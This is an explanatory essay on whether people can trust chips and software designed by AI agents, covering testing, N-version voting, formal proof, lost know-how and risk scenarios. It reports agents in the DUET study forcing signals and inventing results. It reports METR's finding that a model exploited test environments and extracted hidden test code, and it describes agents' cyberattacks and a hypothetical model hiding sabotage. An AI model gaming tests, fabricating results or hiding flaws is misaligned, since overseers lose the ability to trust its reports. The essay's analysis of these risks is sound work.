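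Compilers also give repeatable output. The same source code, compiler version and settings normally produce the same program. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different design. A team that keeps and tests one version is largely unaffected, because the saved Verilog file stays the same. This variation matters much more for regenerative software, where a small edit to the specification could change unrelated parts of the product. Layout software may also rearrange a chip after a small edit, but it is supposed to preserve the chip's function.

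Perhaps nobody knows all of GCC, but its maintainers can explain what each step does and why it should preserve a program's meaning. The developers of a language model can describe how they trained it, but they usually can't explain why it produced one circuit structure rather than another. Even understanding the tool isn't always enough to understand the design. Thompson understood his genetic algorithm perfectly well, but he couldn't use that knowledge to explain how the circuit worked. Understanding a compiler is more useful because each of its steps is meant to preserve the program's meaning.

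The comparison with compilers only partly holds for errors. When a compiler produces faulty code, its maintainers can find the step responsible, fix it and keep the example as a test, which protects every other user. People can often trace an error in a design made by an agent, at least if the design is in ordinary code. Anyone who reads Verilog could have found the faulty jump logic in Verkor's processor. Removing the cause in the agent is much harder. When Bun's agents went wrong, Sumner changed their instructions, which can make a mistake rarer but can't rule it out.

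Compilers also have the advantage of many users. People have compiled so many programs with GCC that someone else has probably already run into most of its common faults. A design that an agent has just finished has no such history of use.

By these standards, a strange-looking radio part can be a better black box than a readable program. Its specification is numerical, and a laboratory can measure the finished part across its whole frequency range. A buyer with those measurements doesn't need an explanation of the tiles, as long as nearby metal doesn't disturb the part and production doesn't vary too much. The code of StrongDM's access-control software may be perfectly clear, but nobody can list everything its users might try.

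### Asking the agent to explain

People who don't understand a design could ask the agent that made it, but for hardware, an agent that has only read the code may give a poor answer. *DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the start-up ChipStack in which the agent forms a hypothesis about how a circuit behaves, tests it with simulation or other tools, and revises it.

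One example concerns a circuit that communicates with other chips over two wires. It sometimes holds the clock wire low to make the other chip wait, and the agent had to describe when this happens. The agent's first description left out a condition. When the agent simulated the inputs it had described, the wait didn't occur. It concluded that it had probably raised the clock wire too early, kept the wire low for longer in a later test, and added the missing condition to its description.

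Smith and colleagues measured the benefit of experiments using an arbiter, a small circuit that lets several users of a shared resource take turns. They gave an agent running on GPT-5 ten properties to prove with a formal verification tool, which either proves that a property always holds or looks for a case that breaks it. The agent proved six properties with experiments and three without. It had only one attempt at each property in each condition, and the study used only one circuit, so luck may explain part of the difference. Reproducing the failed cases in simulation appeared to help most.

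In the most revealing success, the agent first tried to prove that the arbiter never grants access to a user who isn't requesting it in that clock cycle. The tool found counterexamples. The agent worked out that the arbiter responds one cycle late, changed the property to refer to the previous cycle's requests, and proved it. The new property describes the circuit accurately, but the agent had derived its list of properties from the circuit's own code, so it couldn't independently tell whether the delay was intended. Someone who knows what the arbiter is for has to judge that. If the delay had been a bug, the agent would have proved that the bug was always there.

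Some agents also cheated by forcing signals to the required values to reproduce a failure, instead of finding inputs that caused it. In the worst cases, agents invented results. Smith and colleagues recommend strict instructions and a reference to the experiment's log for every claim, but some of the cheating continued despite careful prompting. A log is useful only if somebody checks that it came from the tool and supports the claim.

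A person can learn more by testing an explanation's predictions about something the agent has not seen. Zhou and Sengupta did this with Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools and received the tile patterns as text. For each pattern, the model had to describe an equivalent circuit (a network of familiar components that should behave the same way) and predict the pattern's impedance (its opposition to a signal). The researchers then simulated the circuit exactly as the model described it and compared the result with a simulation of the metal itself, so they could tell whether an error came from the explanation or only from the model's arithmetic.

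The model correctly worked out which pieces were connected in all 22 layouts. To score its impedance predictions, Zhou and Sengupta converted each impedance Z, in ohms, into a reflection coefficient Γ, which describes how much of the signal bounces back:

Γ = (Z − 50) ÷ (Z + 50)

The error is the distance between the predicted and simulated values of Γ. It can range from 0 to 2 for passive parts like these. For the eight designs made by a genetic algorithm, the average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing 50 ohms every time.

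The model got a good deal right, but its explanations contained mistakes that a reader might not notice. It described one design as a ladder of components that steps the impedance down, followed by an inductor, and estimated that the design was meant for 55 GHz, when it was meant for 40 GHz. It misjudged the intended frequency of all five 40 GHz designs, and most of its impedance error came from the circuits it described, not from its calculations. It did better on five random patterns, with an average error of 0.15, so predicting how a pattern behaves is evidently a different skill from recognising its intended purpose.

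Zhou and Sengupta also asked the model to repair seven designs that missed their specifications. It could change up to twelve tiles and run five simulations for each design. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. This result is better evidence of useful understanding than a fluent description, though the tests were small and the repairs have been checked only in simulation.

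Explaining how a part behaves doesn't always explain why it is there. When a genetic algorithm places a tile, the only reason is the score, and a language model asked about its own Verilog may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Thompson's method of fixing cells is one way to test such reasons. If an agent claims that a buffer prevents data loss under heavy load, an engineer can remove the buffer and apply a heavy load. If no data is lost, the explanation is wrong or the test missed the case in which the buffer is needed.

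Even a true explanation may leave people with less understanding than they think. Storey warns that documentation written by AI can give a team only the appearance of understanding, which makes cognitive debt harder to detect. She cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who accept AI's answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the answers are wrong. One of her remedies is for developers to explain to each other code they didn't write. A team could do the same with an agent's design while the agent is switched off, then predict what a change will do and check the predictions in the simulator.

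## Can testing and proof take the place of understanding?

Engineers who learn an agent's design well enough to predict its behaviour use up much of the time the agent saved them. They could skip this if they had another way of knowing that the design works. The argument for skipping it is that if the specification correctly states what a product must do, and a strong enough check confirms that the design meets it, nobody needs to know how it does so. People can then put their effort into the specification and the check.

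*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) presents an ambitious version of this argument. An agent writes a mathematical proof along with its code, and a small, trusted program checks that the code satisfies a 25-line formal specification. Reviewers then read the specification instead of the code. The paper's premise is that reviewing code, not writing it, is now the bottleneck, which fits what Verkor and the builders of coding agents reported. Most teams, however, rely on weaker checks than proof.

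### Three billion hours

A failed test shows that something is wrong. Passed tests are evidence that failures are rare, but how rare depends on how long the testing lasts. Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate λ would get through it only 5 percent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the length of the run:

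t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Testing can show that ordinary software is reliable in a practical amount of time. Showing that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a failure, which is four months on one machine or three hours on a thousand. If failures can kill people, engineers may want less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing that takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the program changes, and agents change programs all the time.

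Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this case at NASA. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for its first failure on one machine, and 114 years on 10,000. (Their target is ten times stricter per hour than the one above, and they calculated an average wait instead of a 95 percent bound.)

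One way to estimate a program's reliability is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach its reliability target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last. Testing faster than real time works for a system that rarely receives input. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much.

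Other specialists largely agree. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

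The best reply is that tests are not the only evidence. An engineer who knows that a design is simple, and can say why each part behaves as it does, has grounds for confidence that no practical amount of testing provides. Butler and Finelli accept that choosing between methods for such systems has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. But people who don't understand a design can't give this reply unless they have a proof.

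### Something to compare with

Running millions of tests requires an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as comparing results with those of a reference model like Spike. Agreement is good evidence that a design works as long as the reference is correct, the inputs resemble real use and the reference covers everything that matters. Spike doesn't cover speed, so slow processors at Verkor passed the comparison.

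Chip designers often have a good reference in the simulators that model a circuit's physics. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes an engineer who asks an agent to measure how a library of basic circuits behaves across manufacturing variations, voltages and temperatures, and leaves it to run overnight. The company says that its simulation engines check the agent's decisions at every step, and that weeks of work now take days. These are marketing claims, but the method is sensible because the engines don't rely on the agent's own assessment of its work, and engineers already trust them.

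A reference program can also settle an ambiguity in the specification without anyone noticing. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a small missile-defence program from a 1980s specification and compared the results with their own reference program. The specification did not say which of two angles to measure at a corner. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification also required a rounded comparison, which sometimes made the answers differ. The researchers counted programs that chose a different angle from the reference program as wrong. Someone has to understand both the problem and the reference program to tell this kind of disagreement about the specification from a bug.

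### Asking a second program

If no reference exists, a team can have a second agent write one from the same specification and take agreement as a good sign. Engineers had this idea long before agents, and called it N-version programming: separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority decides. Suppose each of three versions fails on a given input with probability p. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is:

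P(majority fails) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, the majority would fail about three times in a trillion. That would be far more reliable than a team could confirm by testing directly.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

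The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) later recalculated that chance would produce about 127 such cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once.

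Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other students remembered only one of the two. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. One explanation they considered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same place.

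Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in the million cases that followed. The agents did better than the students, although Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one. Programs again tended to fail on the same inputs, with two or more failing together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

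The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Changing the programming language or the vendor did not prevent this mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

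Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting can't correct an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. These results also come from a single specification.

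Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered much more ground, with 12 models, five languages and 224 programming-contest problems. They measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers:

effectiveness = improvement from voting ÷ improvement expected if failures were independent

The effectiveness of voting was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five, less than half of what the theory predicts. It fell below 0.3 when one model had written all the programs. Using different models helped considerably more than using different languages or rewording the prompt.

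These experiments compared programs only with other programs, but the danger is probably the same when one model writes both a design and its tests. A model that mistakes one circle for another will calculate the expected answers from the wrong circle too, and the design will pass. Many agent systems give the testing to a fresh copy of the model, which removes the influence of the first copy's reasoning but not the gaps in knowledge that both copies share. A different model is a better tester, and expected answers from a published standard, a working product or an expert are better still.

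A team also cannot establish by experiment that its checks are independent enough for life-critical use. Butler and Finelli imagined versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, the team could test for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that its system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

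Disagreement between two versions is more useful than agreement. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. When their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected itself and the crew used other procedures. Engineers could use extra versions, which agents can write with little effort, as a similar alarm without assuming that the versions fail independently.

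### Passing without doing the job

Good results on held-back scenarios such as StrongDM's are evidence that a design works in situations the agent did not prepare for, provided the scenarios resemble real use and the agent can't access them.

Agents sometimes obtain test information that was meant to be hidden from them. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. It counted a case as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated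 with the same basic set-up, though it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

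The gap between 11 and 270 hours comes entirely from how the model got its passes, which someone had to find out by looking at what it had done, because the score doesn't show it. An engineering agent can likewise satisfy a test suite, timing report or simulated customer by the wrong means. Keeping tests out of the agent's reach removes the easiest tricks, but people also need to examine a sample of passes closely. METR says it could become more worried about future models that show much less cheating, because they may have learned to hide it.

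### What a proof covers

A formal proof that a program meets its specification holds for every input the specification covers, so Butler and Finelli's arithmetic does not apply to the faults it rules out. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the specification, the code and the proof. The specification states in a formal language what conditions the inputs and outputs must satisfy. The proof shows that the code meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof. If that checker is sound, the result holds regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

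A proven program can still do the wrong thing. Suppose a bank wants a function that takes a balance b and an amount a, both whole numbers, and returns the balance after a withdrawal:

withdraw(b, a) = b − a if a ≤ b, and otherwise b

The specification has three conditions. If the withdrawal amount a is no more than the balance b, the function subtracts it. If a is more than b, the balance stays the same. A balance that starts at zero or above never ends below zero. The proof is short, because b − a can't be negative when a is at most b, and otherwise nothing changes. It holds for all whole numbers, including negative ones, so a customer with 50 dollars who withdraws −100 ends up with 150. The checker can't detect this bug because the specification should have required a positive amount but didn't. Anyone who tried the function with a negative number would have found the problem at once.

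*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes how agents wrote a large collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The formal specification for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers, did not match the published standard, so a faulty encoder passed the proof. Published test cases, trials with other implementations and people who read the specifications revealed the errors that proof had missed. These checks were weaker than proof but still useful, because they did not take the formal specification as given.

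A proof also depends on a model of the machine. In hardware, a proof about RTL treats every signal as a 0 or a 1, so it would not cover the way Thompson's cells influenced each other, or a signal that arrives late on a hot day. In software, the compiler could introduce an error after the proof. Researchers have therefore proved some compilers correct too, most famously CompCert, a C compiler. De Moura, who is enthusiastic about proof, complained in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) that nobody was doing this for the C compiler Anthropic's agents had built.

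### Agents that write proofs

Verified software has stayed rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand, which usually took far longer than writing the program. Agents could change this. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications in three languages and asked for both code and proof. Each model generally had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. The success rates in 2025 were 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use solvers that fill in many proof steps automatically, while Lean requires a more explicit proof. The tasks also differed between languages, so the difference in rates doesn't only reflect the languages themselves.

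Most of these tasks involved a single function. Progress has been faster on a still narrower job, restoring missing hints to Dafny programs so that the solver can finish the proof. Bursuc and colleagues report that the share solved rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds that 96 percent is the share solved by at least one of the models, while the best single model solved about 89 percent.

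More recent work has moved to larger pieces of software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, writes complete proofs in another proof language, Coq, and does better than systems built for the purpose. Two of those systems had published success rates of 48 and 33 percent on different selections from a standard collection. According to kirancodes, a programming blog, ten agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a verified compiler built with Claude Code and lists formal verification as one of several ways to validate agents' code, alongside tests, audits and checked computations, in which a program checks its results as it runs. For example, a program that factors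 a number can multiply the factors together before returning them, which is much easier than proving in advance that it will always find the right ones.

*Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build entire verified code repositories in Lean. It gives credit only when an agent proves every specification in a repository. Partial scores would mislead, because an agent could earn them by proving the easy specifications. If the agent also writes the code, a missing proof may mean that the code violates the specification and no proof exists. Buyers of "verified" software would benefit from applying the same rule and asking which properties remain unproven.

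Engineers have used formal tools on hardware for years, and agents can now write properties, interpret the counterexamples that a tool finds and direct the search for a proof. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that the properties may look reasonable but be incomplete, over-constrained, vacuous or wrong. A proof can succeed despite any of the first three flaws. For an arbiter, which grants users their turns, a set of properties is incomplete if it forbids two grants at once but never requires a grant, because a circuit that never grants a turn would satisfy it. The set is over-constrained if it assumes that only one user ever makes a request. A property about what happens when two grants coincide is vacuous if they never can. The survey also names design size as a central limitation for both the language models and the formal tools.

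### Who reads the specification?

If an agent writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, a successful proof shows only that the code meets the agent's own specification. Somebody has to check that specification against what people need. This takes less work than reading all the code, but it is still a substantial task, and the evidence so far suggests that other models can't be relied on to do it.

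Bursuc and colleagues used models to translate specifications from one language to another and had a model judge whether each translation was faithful. People then read a random sample and found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, either because the translation had lost a condition or because the human-written original was faulty. The researchers also had to screen the solutions for cheating, such as leaving a placeholder where Lean expects a proof.

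As a partial remedy, *The Prover Is the Judge* recommends that standards bodies publish formal specifications along with their prose. Agents could then prove their work against a document that many experts had read. This suits encryption, file formats and processor instructions, where everyone needs the same behaviour. A product that doesn't exist yet has no published standard, so its makers have to write and read the specification themselves.

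People can test a specification without reading the design. They can look for an absurd program that would satisfy every condition, such as an arbiter that never grants anything. They can also plant faults in the design and see how many make the proof fail. ChipOmni's properties missed most of the planted faults. A person can also try to predict, from the specification alone, what the product will do with an odd input. If the specification doesn't settle this, the agent has decided how the product handles that input.

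Proof can therefore substitute quite well for understanding how code works. Nobody needs to know how a sorting routine works if it has been proven correct. But proof can't replace knowing what the product is for, how people will misuse it and which failures would matter. Engineers have often learned these things by building similar products, and one who thinks of negative withdrawals has probably seen one before. *The Prover Is the Judge* goes further, arguing that engineers must still be able to read and explain the generated code because they remain accountable for it, and that generating code does not by itself teach them the cryptography behind it. Requiring this much understanding seems right for security software but is probably unnecessary for a routine component with a short, complete specification.

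### How often people get a chip right

People who understand their designs still make many mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare agents' checks with perfection. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), produced with the Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 participants, including 320 who worked on custom chips. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

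Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, writes in his post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5 percent of survey respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Two years earlier the figure was 14.4 percent, which was already the lowest in more than twenty years of tracking, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

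Foster warns against naming a single cause. Respondents reported problems with firmware, security, power, timing and ordinary logic errors, and he suggests that the range of things to verify may have grown faster than the methods for verifying them. Participation was especially high among processor and AI-accelerator projects, whose chips are hard to get right, so 5 percent may be too low for chips in general. The long-term trend is uncertain because the study recruited participants differently before 2024, though the 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent.

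AI use doesn't easily explain why chips turn out better or worse. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated into their verification work. The survey can't show whether participants who used AI more produced better chips.

An agent whose first chip failed would thus have done no worse than most human teams. Understanding a design does not reliably prevent faults, and neither do the tests that experienced engineers write. But those teams did eventually get their chips into production, and to do so they had to find faults that every check they thought to run had missed. A company that had relied on the checks alone would have to start learning its design after the chip failed, or trust the agent to find the fault.

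## What could go wrong when nobody understands the design?

A company that can't explain its own product may do well for years, as long as its checks catch most faults and an agent can repair the rest. The fear of something worse depends on a chain of events. Competition pushes companies to delegate more engineering, and their people understand less of the result. The companies then lose the skills and records they would need to take the work back. People don't notice faults or wrong goals, or can't correct them, and agents have also built the tools people would use to look for them.

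Each step makes the next more likely without making it certain. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 33 percent chance of happening (0.8⁵). Nobody knows the real figures, which must differ greatly between a phone app and a power station. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

### Pressure to delegate

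In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that let AI systems decide. An expert takes years to train, while a company can run another copy of an agent for the price of the computing. Verkor complains that human review is the bottleneck, which suggests that engineering companies would feel this pressure there first.

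Most companies seem to have changed little so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That overall figure can hide large changes in a few industries, probably including software. Competition can also favour careful companies, because customers leave a supplier whose products keep failing. It rewards delegating carelessly to AI mainly when faults take a long time to appear or hurt someone other than the customer.

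The experiments on cognitive debt support the next step, at least for individuals and small programs. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills may decline before AI can replace them, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects agents to write all Verilog by 2030 has little reason to spend years learning it, and a chip company has little reason to train her. If the agents turn out worse than expected, the company will need engineers it never trained. Stanford Law School warns that people may formally remain overseers but check the work less closely and lose the skills they need to catch a serious failure.

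### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Organisations can lose know-how even without AI. One expensive case involved Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, was planning to make Fogbank again as part of a programme to keep old warheads in service for another 20 to 30 years. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the federal auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, reported that NNSA had few records of how the material was made in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the production facilities.

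NNSA recognised the problem and made a sensible plan to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did less work in the pilot plant than planned because it moved the money to other programmes. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time.

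The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million. Fixing production took $22 million of that, and developing a substitute after all took $23 million. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

GAO mainly blames poor risk management and notes that the new plant's delay almost exactly matched the programme's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also reads the report as evidence of mismanagement rather than missing expertise. But the plant's late opening did so much damage because people needed those two years to relearn the process.

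Staff did relearn how to make Fogbank by reconstructing the process from historical records, according to a 2009 Los Alamos journal article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. A reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the new material as "as good as, if not better than, the original".

Fogbank therefore shows that lost know-how can be expensive to recover, but not that it is gone for good. NNSA had some records, plenty of money and a customer that could wait. A software company has the advantage that its old code doesn't wear out and can be copied exactly, but it could still repeat NNSA's overconfidence. GAO notes that NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". Managers whose staff used to write code by hand may likewise assume that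 their staff could go back to it.

### Who checks the checkers?

There is less evidence for the later steps in the chain, but in 2026 even leading laboratories sometimes learned late what their agents had done. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face a week earlier, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A faulty design can stay hidden longer than an attack because it may harm nobody until unusual conditions arise.

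Agents already build some of the tools that would reveal such faults. StrongDM's agents, for example, wrote the imitation services that the company uses to test its software. Engineers soon investigate a checking tool that rejects good designs, but they have no reason to look at one that accepts bad designs, because work goes smoothly. Over the years, a collection of tools could therefore accumulate the second, more dangerous kind of mistake, even if nobody intends harm.

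This is probably the easiest step to prevent, because people don't have to understand every tool. A proof checker, for example, can be small enough for experts to read in full, but most products depend on much larger tests and simulators.

If every step in the chain did happen, the result could be at least three kinds of harm, and protecting against one may do little to prevent the others.

### An accident nobody can diagnose

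Suppose a hospital group relies on agents to write and maintain the program that sends prescriptions to its wards. After three good years, the group has cut its software team from twelve people to two, who write specifications. One night the program sends some prescriptions twice. An agent finds a plausible cause and changes the code, and all the tests pass. Nine days later it happens again. The agent has made many other changes since, so the staff can't tell whether this is the old fault or a new one. They switch the program off, but few nurses remember how to manage prescriptions on paper, and patients wait hours for their medicines.

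The staff still have control in the narrow sense that they can stop the program, but they can no longer do so without harming patients. People are capable of understanding the code, but outside experts would perhaps need a few weeks to learn it, and the wards need the program by morning.

Milder versions of this have happened, as in the failure of Dex Horthy's dark factory. Stanford Law School accepts that agents may write better code than people do, and sees the greatest risk in the failures that nobody can explain or fix. Fewer failures could then cause more harm in total:

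hours lost per year = failures per year × average hours to recover

A program that fails twelve times a year for an hour each time is down for 12 hours. One that fails twice a year for three days each time is down for 144 hours. A company that counts failures but not how long they last would think the second program was better.

### The same flaw in many products

Suppose that makers of door locks, ticket machines and payment terminals separately ask the same model for code that checks whether a security certificate has expired. The model handles leap years wrongly each time. On the morning of 29 February 2028, products from forty companies reject valid certificates. Each company had tested its product, but the model had also written the tests, and none covered that date.

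People make mistakes with leap years too, and the experiments on separately written programs found shared errors among both students and agents. But one popular model can write code for far more companies than any programmer could, so its mistakes spread further. A customer who buys from two suppliers as a precaution may see both products fail together.

Widely shared software has caused failures like this before, but when products contain the same library, its maintainers can issue one fix and companies can search for the library by name. The forty companies share no library. The model may have written the faulty code differently each time, so nobody has a list of the affected products, and each company must find the fault itself.

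Companies could probably still fix a shared software fault quickly. Once one company published the cause, the others could ask agents to search their code for it, and most might have a fix within a day. Companies that used a different model might not have the fault at all. A shared flaw in manufactured chips would be much worse, since owners might have to replace the chips.

### A flaw somebody hid

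Ordinary testing works reasonably well against accidental faults because nobody is trying to hide them from the tests, but a saboteur would try to hide deliberate ones. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system (not the Adrian Thompson who evolved the tone circuit), explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why even reading the source code may not reveal sabotage.

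Someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly adds a weakness to a program it translates and passes the alteration on whenever it translates a new version of itself. The saboteur could then remove every trace from the compiler's source code, and anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that such flaws become harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

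In one possible scenario, an intruder tampers with an agent that builds chip-design tools. The agent delivers a new layout tool whose source code looks clean, but the tool adds a weakness to some of the chips it lays out. The chips pass every routine test because the weakness does nothing until someone activates it. Other agents use the tool to help build its successor, which inherits the flaw. A researcher discovers the flaw four years later, when the chips are already in telephone networks around the world.

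Engineers who fully understood the chip's RTL would have missed this flaw, because it was never in the RTL. So human understanding of source code has never fully protected against sabotage. But sabotage is easier when nobody at a company reads the code, since even a fairly obvious weakness may go unnoticed. Tampering with one popular model could also affect many more products than bribing one employee.

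David A. Wheeler later developed a test for the attack on compilers. An engineer rebuilds the suspect compiler with a second, independent one and compares the results. The test works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden flaw, and it is harder to be sure of that if the same model wrote both.

A model could also hide a flaw without an outside saboteur if training had given it goals of its own, though there is much less evidence for this. The cheating that METR caught helped a model pass the task it had been given. Hiding a weakness for later use would require a goal that outlasted the task, so the cheating is a reason to look for such behaviour but not evidence that it has happened.

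### Gradual disempowerment

People might still be able to recover from any of these three outcomes, even if it did great harm. Kulveit and colleagues fear an irreversible loss of human influence, which they argue could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies would lose that reason, and people would also lose much of their power to steer these systems.

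If people lose influence in one area, they could lose it faster in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on influencing politicians who might otherwise have protected those workers. In the milder case, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worst case, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly lead to extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes many small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

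Only part of this argument depends on engineering. People could understand every chip and program and still lose their wages to AI, and the paper hardly mentions technical design in its claims about culture and government. But engineering matters to the claim that the loss would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". If people also couldn't run or rebuild the systems that supply their water and power, a vote to take the work back would have little effect.

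Engineers also restrain their employers, because a company with a dangerous project has to find people willing to build it, and those people can refuse or warn the public. Kulveit and colleagues expect harmful industries to have no trouble finding competent AI workers. Whether they are right depends on what work the agents refuse, so AI developers' decisions about refusals would matter more as agents replaced engineers.

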